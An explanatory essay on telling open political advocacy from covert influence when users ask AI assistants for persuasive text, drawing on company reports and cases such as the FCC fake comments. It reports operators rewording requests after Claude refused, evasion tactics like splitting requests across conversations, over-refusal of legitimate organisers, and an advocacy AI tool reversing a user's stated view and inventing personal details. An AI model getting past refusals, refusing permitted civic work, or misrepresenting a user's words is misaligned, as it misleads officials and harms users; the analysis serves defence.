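# Telling legitimate political advocacy from covert influence when users ask an AI assistant for persuasive content

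## The request and what the assistant cannot see

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write political letters, speeches, social media posts and public comments for users. Much of that text is advocacy, an open attempt to win support for a position, a candidate or a policy. Some of it goes to influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them or their intent. The companies that run the assistants want to help with advocacy and not with influence operations, but an advocate and a covert operator can ask for the same thing in the same words.

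Suppose a user types, "Write 50 letters to the county board opposing the planned data center, each in the voice of a different resident." Many people in the United States sincerely oppose data centers. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026), a study of local government meetings, found that residents were less supportive than officials when both discussed the same proposals.

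The user might be a local organiser who has gone door to door, found 50 neighbours willing to sign, and now wants drafts for them to correct. Campaigns routinely draft letters for their supporters. On Action Network, a site for petitions and letter campaigns, the page *No Data Center in Stokes County* gives residents a finished letter against rezoning more than 1,800 acres, with a blank for their name. The main difference is that the organiser's letters would not all read alike.

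Or the user might work for a consultancy whose client, perhaps a rival developer, does not want the board to know it is paying. Some residents may well sign anyway. A hidden funder can support a data center as easily as oppose one. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) compares the tech industry's efforts with earlier campaigns that included fake recycling coalitions.

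The user might also be a foreign operator who has no neighbours in the county and will post the letters under invented names. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably in China, that posed as Americans in this debate. The request could also come from someone running pages like those in 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI*, which describes hundreds of pages with names like "Life in Texas" turning out AI-made images against data centers, each tailored to the page's state.

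### What the board would believe

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone thinks or does, and it is not suspect in itself. Deception is the attempt to give someone a false belief. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes the condition that the person has not consented to the false belief and would not consent if they understood what was happening.

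The 50 letters could deceive the board even if every sentence in them were true, because a board learns from the number of letters as well as from their arguments. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement relies on people having to spend some effort to show their opinion. Fifty letters suggest 50 residents who cared enough to write. If the organiser sent the request, that is roughly right, though the drafts took less effort than the board may suppose. If the consultancy sent it, the number of residents may be right but the board will be wrong about who started the campaign, and if the foreign operator sent it, there are no residents behind the letters.

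Anthropic does not count it as lying when Claude writes a persuasive essay on request, since both sides know that the essay is not a statement of Claude's views. Whether Claude should help a user mislead someone else falls under the company's principles on avoiding harm, which are separate from those on Claude's own honesty. The assistant can therefore write in a resident's voice without deceiving the requester, but it does not know whether the requester will use the text to mislead the board.

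### What reaches the assistant

An assistant works from the text it receives, including the user's message and the earlier turns of the conversation. This text often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the business that built the product and which the user may not be able to see. It may also include files the user has uploaded and results from tools such as web search. Anthropic notes that in some products no person is typing, because a business runs the model inside an automated pipeline.

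The extra material sometimes helps. A system prompt for a neighbourhood association's writing tool makes it more likely that the sender is the organiser, while an instruction to vary the spelling mistakes so that nobody connects the letters makes it less likely. A spreadsheet with 50 names and addresses is harder to interpret. It looks like the work of someone who has talked to the neighbours, but it could equally come from a voter file, so real names do not show that the people listed have consented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of misuse that the company found and stopped, describes a commercial platform for election manipulation in Malaysia whose builders had loaded census data and millions of real voter records.

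The assistant cannot check who the requester is, who is paying, whether any neighbour has agreed to sign, or where the letters will go. The user can volunteer some of this, for example by writing "My neighbours have all agreed". Anthropic accepts that unverified reasons like this can make an innocent reading more likely and can move part of the responsibility onto a person who lies, but the consultancy and the foreign operator can write the same thing.

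The assistant also knows nothing about the residents it is supposed to speak for, so it will make up details, such as a retired nurse with a private well or a father whose son has asthma. The organiser's neighbours can strike out whatever is untrue before they sign, but the foreign operator wants invented residents and has no reason to remove them.

How much the assistant can see depends on the product. An assistant that only produces text cannot see what happens to the letters after the user copies them. An assistant that controls a web browser and fills in the county's comment form 50 times under 50 names can see both the destination and the pattern. A requester can also reveal less by asking for each letter in a separate conversation. If the product keeps no memory between conversations, the assistant cannot tell that there are 50 letters.

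### Who else can intervene, and what they know

Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because the company and the businesses that use its models have their own safeguards. Those safeguards rely on different information and generally act later, when some of the damage may already have happened.

When the model answers, it can see only the conversation. Its advantage is that the letters have not been written yet, so it can still ask the requester a question. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) classes refusals as friction, which seems right because a requester can rephrase after being refused. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused some requests from the people behind the Malaysian platform, they negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

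Automated classifiers are programs that scan conversations for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes them as part of an always-on defence alongside a team of investigators. A classifier works from the same words as the model, so it has no better evidence about the neighbours. But if the company compares the classifier's results across an account, it might pick up 50 requests for a single letter that the model handled one by one.

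Human investigators at the AI company can look at the whole account, including phone numbers, connection data, uploaded files and past prompts. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team, and OpenAI has an Intelligence and Investigations team, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. In the China-linked case, OpenAI had prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for comments in the voices of Americans, connections through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and a work report describing the team's aims. In another case, Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account, partly because the sites shared hosting, and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

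A foreign operator who requests the 50 letters is likely to leave traces that do not fit a county resident. A consultancy that writes in English from an office in the state capital, on an ordinary paid business account, may leave none. In two of the operations that Anthropic describes, an advertising or marketing firm ran the deception alongside its ordinary commercial work. The published cases include only operations that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to how visible more careful operators are.

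An AI company can see little of what happens to a text after it is published. Anthropic says its visibility ends when an operation goes live, and OpenAI says it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. Social platforms can see when an account opened, who follows it and which accounts post the same thing at the same time, but they cannot see the prompts or the client's name. Their evidence can still be enough for them to act. X appears to have suspended a set of accounts that OpenAI linked to a second China-based campaign, and to have done so without relying on OpenAI's assessment. The accounts were all opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

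Letters to a county board, however, may never appear on a social platform. They arrive by email, and whoever opens the inbox has to check them. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regulator in Southern California, received about 20,000 suspect emails before its board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. According to Planning Magazine, staff examined language patterns and metadata, then contacted roughly 175 of the apparent senders. Five answered, and three of those said they had sent nothing. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the agency did not firmly conclude that AI had written them. Still, the agency could ask the people named on the emails whether they had sent them, which no AI company can easily do.

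Law enforcement usually acts last but can find out the most. In July 2026 New Mexico's attorney general opened an investigation into letters supporting Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI, after residents complained that someone had used their names and email addresses without permission. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG to investigate 'alleged fraudulent' letters supporting Project Jupiter*, reports that one letter carried a state legislator's official address. Residents in three cities traced theirs to encounters with canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts. Nothing in the report points to AI, and the canvassers may have simply collected the details on paper. Prosecutors can demand contracts and payment records, so they are the most likely to discover who hired a consultancy. But this investigation began three days after the public comment period closed, and prosecutors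 mostly couldn't reach a foreign operator.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant asked for the 50 letters can make either of two mistakes. It can write them for the consultancy or the foreign operator and so help mislead the board, or it can refuse the organiser, which is known as over-refusal.

There is little evidence that covert campaigns change minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they move public opinion. Most of the material that Anthropic uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. These findings are less reassuring for a letter campaign, which doesn't have to find an audience as a social media campaign does. Its letters go straight to the handful of board members it needs to reach. A small county is also unlikely to have investigators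 like a platform's, so other safeguards are less likely to catch these letters than posts on X.

This mistake also harms honest residents. Dylan Plummer, a campaign advisor at the environmental group Sierra Club, told Planning Magazine that each additional AI comment makes all comments less credible, and that the barriers agencies put up in response will discourage people from taking part. Cabaldon has introduced a bill, SB 1159, that would let California agencies disregard AI-generated feedback. If an agency could not tell fabricated comments from AI drafts that residents had read and signed, it might ignore both.

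The other mistake, refusing a legitimate organiser, does real harm, though "silencing" is a strong word for it because the organiser can still write letters by hand. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company narrowed an earlier blanket restriction after users said it had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. A refusal also hurts an organiser with a job and a hearing next Tuesday more than it hurts a consultancy, which can pay copywriters, or a foreign operator, which can run an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download) on its own machines. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running such models locally.

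OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, rules out using them for "eroding participation in civic processes". Fake residents erode participation by crowding out real ones, but refusing to help the organiser also erodes it slightly.

A company that counts only how often its model helps with harmful requests can improve its score by refusing more legitimate ones, and vice versa. Anthropic therefore tests its models on 300 harmful election-related requests and 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would fail half the test. Someone has to sort these prompts beforehand. Nobody could sort the requests for the 50 letters, because the organiser, the consultancy and the foreign operator all sent the same prompt.

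## What makes political influence covert

The three possible senders of the 50 letters differ in what they would hide from the county board. Companies that look for influence operations define them mainly by this kind of concealment, but they disagree about what has to be hidden, and one company's definition does not strictly require hiding anything.

### How the companies define it

Social platforms dealt with the problem before AI companies did, and Facebook's term for it, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", is the most widely adopted. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, when it removed 32 Pages and accounts and said it did not want people "creating networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are", or about what they are doing (Facebook, 2018). François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency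 Reporting*, recount that Facebook nearly chose "coordinated inauthentic activity" but did not want the acronym CIA.

By 2020 the rule was narrower, applying only when several accounts, Pages or groups worked together and fake accounts were central to the operation. A later version added that the operators had to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, pursue strategic objectives and "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version, in *Inauthentic Behavior* by Facebook's parent company Meta, still requires false identities and adversarial methods but no longer requires strategic objectives or a focus on public debate, so a network of invented customers praising a face cream could now qualify.

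Meta has also shortened its list of forbidden deceptions. It used to ban the use of fake accounts or Pages to mislead people about an entity's identity, purpose or origin, about how popular something was, or about who owned or controlled a Page. The general rule now lists only identity and origin, although Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* standard for advertisers still lists popularity and purpose. Fake followers may still break the general rule, since it covers the identity of an audience as well as a speaker. But the rule does not seem to cover a client secretly paying 500 real people to post under their own names, because nobody has used an inauthentic account.

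OpenAI's definition is looser about method. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. OpenAI used almost the same words in May 2024. The definition requires no fake account or network, so one person could meet it. Hidden intentions are also enough, even if everyone knows who is speaking. That is very broad, because most people in politics keep some of their intentions to themselves. Only the word "deceptive" excludes ordinary reticence, such as that of a council member who backs a popular bill mainly to embarrass a rival and doesn't say so.

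In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic defines influence operations by their aim, as efforts to manipulate the information environment "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people think or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". This is the only one of the three definitions to mention sponsorship, which is what the consultancy is hiding. But the word "typically" means that concealment is usual, not required, so the definition could also cover someone who sets out to distort a debate under their own name.

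Other platforms define covert influence slightly differently. X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be "transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity", whereas Meta's general rule no longer mentions popularity. According to Pegum's *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (2024), TikTok's investigators look for accounts that coordinate with each other, mislead users or TikTok's systems, and try to manipulate public debate. TikTok's earlier rule, in *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), did not mention coordination and could have applied to a single account. Google, which owns YouTube, reports on "coordinated influence operation campaigns", but François and douek found in 2021 that it had never precisely defined them.

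### Actors, behaviour and content

None of these rules concerns whether the message is true. The reasons are clearest in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), in which Camille François, then at the network analysis company Graphika, separated three things that can make a campaign deceptive. The actor may knowingly run a campaign while hiding their identity and intent. The behaviour may be deceptive, as when a few people use automated accounts or paid engagement to look like a crowd. Or the content may be harmful in itself, such as false medical advice or a doctored video.

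A campaign can involve all three. On September 11, 2014, a set of Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the reports as a hoax. People learned only later that the accounts, which had looked unconnected, were working together to create the impression of a local panic. The platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, was behind them.

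The content gave this campaign away first because it was false and anyone in the parish could check it. Most campaigns are harder to detect from their content. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these networks share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from an authentic source. A platform that removed posts for their content would miss most operations or have to remove a lot of ordinary opinion.

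Judging influence by the actor behind it can work when that actor is a known organisation. In April 2018, Facebook took down a set of accounts solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them. But a platform often cannot tell who is behind a new network. Twitter had to correct one of its disclosures because it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia. It later associated them with Venezuela.

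Platforms could still judge behaviour, which they could observe directly, and doing so let them say they were not taking sides. When Facebook removed two Russian networks in January 2019, Gleicher (2019) stressed in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that the company was acting on the accounts' behaviour, not their posts. François noted that the technology industry had settled on behaviour, while governments focused mostly on content.

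Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* extends the scheme with a fourth element, distribution, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. These additions help describe how an operation spreads and how much it matters, but they do not change what makes it covert.

An AI assistant must rely mostly on content, which the platforms found to be the least reliable sign of covert influence. But requesters sometimes describe their behaviour too. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, the operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. That instruction was meant to mislead readers, even though the comments themselves might have been unremarkable.

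### What an audience can be deceived about

"Inauthentic" and "covert" each cover several deceptions that can occur separately. With the 50 letters, the board could be misled about who is speaking, who is paying, how many people agree, or whether those people came to their views independently.

The most familiar form of covert influence is an invented speaker. Russian military intelligence used the false persona Guccifer 2.0, one of François's examples. The French advertising agency that Anthropic exposed signed its articles with the names of invented journalists.

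A campaign can hide payment even when every speaker is real, as in the consultancy's case. Knowing that the client was a rival developer would give the board a reason to ask why it was so concerned about the county's groundwater, though it would not refute anything in the letters.

Audience numbers can also be faked when the speaker is genuine. On the election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. These views would have misled people about how many were watching, though not about whose account it was.

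People can easily mistake a large number of voices for independent agreement. Fifty residents who each decide to write tell the board more than 50 who sign one person's draft. News outlets can mislead in this way too. On September 11, 2025, the French agency's websites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A reader who found the story on two of the sites might have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

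Political influence can be covert even when the content is true. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a Cambridge University Press article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, reposted under another professor's name. Even sound scholarship could lend false authority to the institute, which also published an index flattering to Russia.

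People can also spread falsehoods openly. In September 2021 Facebook shut down much of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory and resistance to pandemic restrictions. According to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), the company needed a new policy to do this, one covering groups that spread misinformation or hate without breaking its standards on inauthenticity.

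The definitions do not cover the same deceptions:

| What the audience gets wrong | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Named | Named | Named, as "origin" | Named |
| Who is paying | Only behind false identities | If the payer counts as an actor | Named, as "sponsorship" | Possibly, as "source" |
| How many agree | Named only for advertisers | Not named | Not named | Named, as "popularity" |
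| Whether speakers are independent | Only behind false identities | Not named | Named, as "coordination" | For accounts with one operator |
| Whether the content is true | Not required | Not required | Possibly relevant, as "distort" | Separate rule on misleading media |

### Coordinated or not, authentic or not

The two traits named in Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" can occur separately, and neither is damning alone. In June 2020, fans of the Korean band BTS organised donations under the hashtag #MatchAMillion, which The Intercept (2020) counted among the most widely coordinated efforts of those weeks. They were real fans who coordinated deliberately to raise money.

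Political action can also be authentic and, at least at first, uncoordinated. WhoWhatWhy's *In Politics, K-Pop Fans Turn Up the Volume* (2020) traces a prank on Donald Trump's Tulsa rally to a TikTok video by Mary Jo Laupp, a 51-year-old from Fort Dodge, Iowa. Laupp spoke for herself and told viewers what she wanted them to do.

In March 2019, Facebook removed a coordinated, inauthentic network of 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. Facebook said it did so because the people behind the network "coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves".

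The remaining combination, inauthentic but uncoordinated, is harder to find. A possible example is an operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who worked alone and used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude write invented news in batches. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party then out of power, and were meant for livestreams to rural supporters. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of it. However, videos matching the operator's output appeared on several channels. TikTok treats accounts under one operator as coordinated, and Meta's rule also covers a network that one individual controls. If coordination means coordination between accounts rather than people, a lone operator with three accounts is coordinated, and only a single false account is uncoordinated.

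Real cases also move between these categories. The day after Laupp's video, 16-year-old Claire Hanley posted one that spread the idea among K-pop fans, and soon a crowd was acting together with nobody in charge. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* warns researchers, policymakers and platforms that it is a persistent challenge to distinguish orchestrated operations from "the emergent, organic behaviors of an online crowd". A single operation can also combine false organisers with sincere members. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), the Internet Research Agency set up groups about Black Lives Matter that filled with sincere posts from people committed to the cause.

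### Four cases near the line

RT, a Russian state broadcaster, puts its name on what it airs, so viewers can know who is speaking and who pays. Under OpenAI's definition, RT's ordinary output is therefore covert only if RT hides its intentions. Anthropic's definition can include that output. Anthropic's list of influence operations includes a case in which an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. In 2021, Facebook also used "influence operations" broadly enough to include overt state media, but kept "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for campaigns with fake accounts.

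It seems better not to class open broadcasting as covert, however slanted it is, because an audience that knows the source can discount it. Platforms have other tools for open broadcasting. For example, TikTok labels state-affiliated media and stops them from advertising outside the country where they are registered.

Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic is an example of covert influence. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking actor in the capital, Bangui, chose the topics, supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts. The station presented the results as the work of Central Africans. Listeners could have heard the same opinions on RT, but there they would have known that the opinions came from Russia.

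A lone blogger who writes about county politics under a pen name also conceals an identity. Without the word "deceptive", OpenAI's definition would cover anyone who does this in the hope of changing a vote. But an obvious pen name withholds the writer's identity without asserting a false one, and readers know that they don't know who is writing. X explicitly allows pseudonymous accounts, and François argued that banning them would silence vulnerable people while doing little to stop well-funded operators. The blogger would become deceptive by falsely claiming to be a nurse at the county hospital, or by taking a developer's money while posing as a disinterested neighbour.

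The K-pop fans who flooded the hashtag #WhiteLivesMatter in June 2020 are harder to classify than they look. They posted clips of their favourite performers until serious posts were difficult to find, but they did not pretend to be anyone else or exaggerate their numbers. Pegum says that TikTok permits people to campaign together if they do so authentically. X permits that too, but its spam rule now forbids using popular hashtags "with an intent to subvert or manipulate a conversation". That seems to describe what the fans did, though the objection would be to the disruption rather than to any deception.

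Some of the same fans also reserved tickets for the Tulsa rally and did not turn up. This was deceptive, because reserving a ticket implies an intention to come, and it was meant to fool the people counting reservations. OpenAI's definition could cover this if read literally. Most people would hesitate to group a teenage prank with the work of a military intelligence agency, which suggests that whether something is covert should be judged separately from how serious it is.

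Covert political influence can be entirely domestic. CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* (2020) describes how an affiliate of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, paid teenagers in Phoenix to post identical political messages in 2020. Facebook and Twitter both suspended accounts. Shannon McGregor, a researcher quoted by CJR, pointed out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in a coordinated way. This effort was covert because the teenagers posed as unaffiliated voters. If they had said who was paying them, readers would have known that the identical posts were part of a paid campaign.

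Whether an operation is covert does not depend on its nationality, although nationality has affected the penalty. Under its 2019 policy, Facebook removed the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved in a domestic campaign that was not run for a government. If the operation was foreign or run for a government, Facebook also removed the people and organisations behind it.

### Who applies the definition

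The legal scholar evelyn douek objected in 2020 that the category of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" rests on judgements that platforms present as technical. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes her central argument: "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree". She wrote that hardly anything online is entirely authentic or free of attempts to game the algorithms. If so, platform employees have to decide how much coordination and inauthenticity to allow.

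ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020) described Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery", and EU DisinfoLab (2021) observed that the term had never been clearly defined and that its meaning varied between platforms. WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* argued that platforms had blurred the line between coordinated behaviour and ordinary campaigning, and that they responded differently each time supporters promoted a hashtag.

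François and douek's comparison of disclosures shows that platforms did not always report the same campaigns. Facebook reported the campaign linked to Turning Point USA as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Twitter left it out of its public archive of information operations, which was for campaigns it could tie to a state, and it did not appear in Google's bulletins. Google and Twitter included Spamouflage, a large China-based operation, in their disclosures, but Facebook did not. Some of these differences may reflect what each company found on its own service. But a platform could also choose the label that suited it, because it had to publish details about a network it called an influence operation, whereas it could report the same accounts only as part of a total if it called them spam.

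Governments can also exploit the vagueness. France sent Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own covert network there. Facebook removed the French network too, which is some evidence that it applied the rule to a government that was helping it.

The platforms' main reply is that judging behaviour keeps them out of political disputes. Meta describes its standards as "agnostic of content or ideology". Gleicher added that Facebook acted against lesser inauthentic behaviour only under specific protocols it had reviewed and approved internally. The company also gave some outside researchers access to networks before removing them. Reddit gave a practical reason for secrecy in 2018, saying it had been quiet about Russian activity because it did not want to tip its hand during an investigation. Pegum says covert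 networks hide the links between their accounts, so finding them usually takes technical data that outsiders do not have.

These replies answer only part of the objection. A rule can ignore ideology and still be vague, and internal approval does little to reassure someone who distrusts the approvers. In October 2020 Facebook promised a series of reports on grey areas, but a year later it had published only the first. Still, douek's point about degrees applies much more strongly to some deceptions than to others. Deciding how much coordination is too much takes judgement, while whether a retired nurse named in a letter exists is a question of fact.

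Facebook also faced the opposite complaint, that its test was too narrow. CJR describes a leaked internal report on Stop the Steal, the campaign that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The report concluded that the emphasis on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people. The policy Facebook used against Querdenken later that year closed this gap by letting it act without finding anyone inauthentic, but Facebook could then no longer claim to be judging only deception.

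AI companies have at least as much discretion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions both depend on the word "manipulate", which a campaign's opponents could apply to almost any effective tactic. Outsiders are also less able to check the companies' decisions. When Anthropic publishes the addresses of fake news sites, researchers can visit the sites, but they can't see the conversations that led the company to ban the account.

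## Ghostwriting, form letters and false grassroots support

James Madison drafted a version of George Washington's Farewell Address in 1792, Alexander Hamilton wrote a longer one in 1796, and Washington revised the result and signed it. Few people would call the address a deception. Politics has always relied on ghostwriting, so the 50 letters to the county board are not dishonest merely because an assistant drafted them.

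### Why people accept borrowed words

A politician who delivers a speech takes responsibility for it. They can cut any line they dislike, and voters will hold them to the rest. When a governor promises a tax cut, the audience learns that the governor has promised one, even if someone else wrote the sentence.

Form letters work similarly. Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* asks supporters to write to the South Coast Air Quality Management District in favour of gas-appliance rules that its board later rejected. Bay Area Clean Air's *Standard Sign On* invites residents around San Francisco to sign a message about similar rules there, and promises to deliver "your name and message straight to the board". People who sign may contribute little except their names, but the board learns from each name that one more resident holds this view. An official who receives 500 copies of the same letter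 can also see that somebody organised them.

A volunteer reading a phone script normally begins by naming the campaign, so the listener knows the words are the campaign's and would not mistake ten such calls for ten independent opinions.

These practices might be acceptable because the person named exists, that person agrees to the message, and the audience is not misled about how many people hold the view or who organised them. Washington's address, an ordinary form letter and a phone script meet all three conditions, so judging how much each condition matters requires cases that meet some and fail others.

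An invented resident cannot agree to anything, so asking whether a resident consented also covers whether that resident exists. Checking existence separately is still useful because a county clerk can look up a name on the voter roll without contacting anyone. But a sender who copies real names from a list will pass that check.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

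Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to repeal net neutrality rules. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each, and half a million fake letters to Congress. Law & Crime reported that the comments used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge or consent.

The campaign had hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketers, to find people who would sign. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the investigators' finding that these firms attracted consumers with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly every firm hired to enrol people "simply fabricated consumers' responses". They copied names and addresses they already held and reported that those people had joined. One firm used information stolen in a data breach and posted online.

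Fluent, the largest of the firms named, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Fluent and two other firms agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000 in total. The broadband companies paid no penalty. The attorney general found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

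A sponsor can therefore believe that people have consented when they have not. A consultancy that tells an assistant that 50 residents have agreed to sign may be repeating in good faith what a subcontractor made up.

If the lead generators had done their job, and millions of real people had agreed to a comment, perhaps for a gift card, the campaign would have met the conditions of existence and consent but still misled the FCC about why those people were commenting. Internal documents showed that the industry wanted to create an appearance of "widespread grassroots support" and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* quotes the attorney general's office as saying that the campaign passed off industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support".

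Some of the fake comments sent to the FCC supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the country. The student may have sincerely supported the rules, but the 7.7 million comments still represented only one person's opinion.

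### What happened in Southern California

The roughly 20,000 emails against the Southern California rules came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink ran the campaign. He is a public affairs consultant and a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation.

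That headline overstates the reporters' findings, since they wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the campaign used any, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who supported the rules, does not believe Clevinger's denial.

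It is also unclear whether the senders consented. Of the 172 people the agency contacted, two confirmed their letters, three disowned theirs and the rest did not reply. Taken at face value, these replies mean that between 3 and 170 of the letters were sent without the named person's knowledge. The five replies are weak evidence about the other people, because someone startled by the question has more reason to answer than someone who remembers clicking a button. Someone who disowned a letter might also have clicked through a form and forgotten it. The Sierra Club (2026) states that some of the comments used people's names without consent, and the three denials support that claim but not a much broader one.

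Staff also noticed that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. These details are suspicious, but an advocacy platform might send mail for many real users from one address, and a carelessly written template could thank the wrong official.

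CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each of the 20,000 emails came from a different person, about one in 25 responded, which is not implausible. Klink says that the campaign made it easy for residents to voice their concerns and was part of a wider effort in which almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Even if all of this is true, the board received the emails without learning who had paid to solicit them.

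The evidence about consent is clearer in North Carolina, where CiviClick was involved in a mass email campaign for a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to people they took for constituents and found that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that California lawmakers had asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign. CiviClick's records might show who had consented and to what.

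It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Klink claimed in a sponsored magazine article that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was assessing his own campaign. The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written in the week of the vote, describes many speakers from the gas company, the property industry and local governments. Still, the vote was 7–5, so the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides.

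### A real person with the wrong opinion

Someone can agree to send a letter without agreeing to what it says. In August 2026 Rachel Antell, a documentary producer, visited the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that had been texting Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing to stop the takeover, and the site offered to help visitors write to him.

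In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes typing 14 words that thanked Bonta for trying to block the merger. The site's AI tool produced a letter with Antell's name, email address and ZIP code that urged Bonta to "drop your opposition". The tool also added a line about a time when finding steady work had "felt impossible", which Antell had never mentioned.

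Users could review a letter before the tool sent it, so nothing had been forged yet. But a visitor in a hurry might have pressed "send" without reading the letter, and Bonta would then have received a letter in a real Californian's name expressing an opinion that person rejected.

Tanner Kelly, the group's co-founder, told Antell (2026) that this "should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards against inventing personal details. He also pointed out that Antell had knowingly entered a contrary answer to see what the system would do. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* adds that the tool soon closed. Antell's experience is one person's and does not show how often the software changed anyone else's view.

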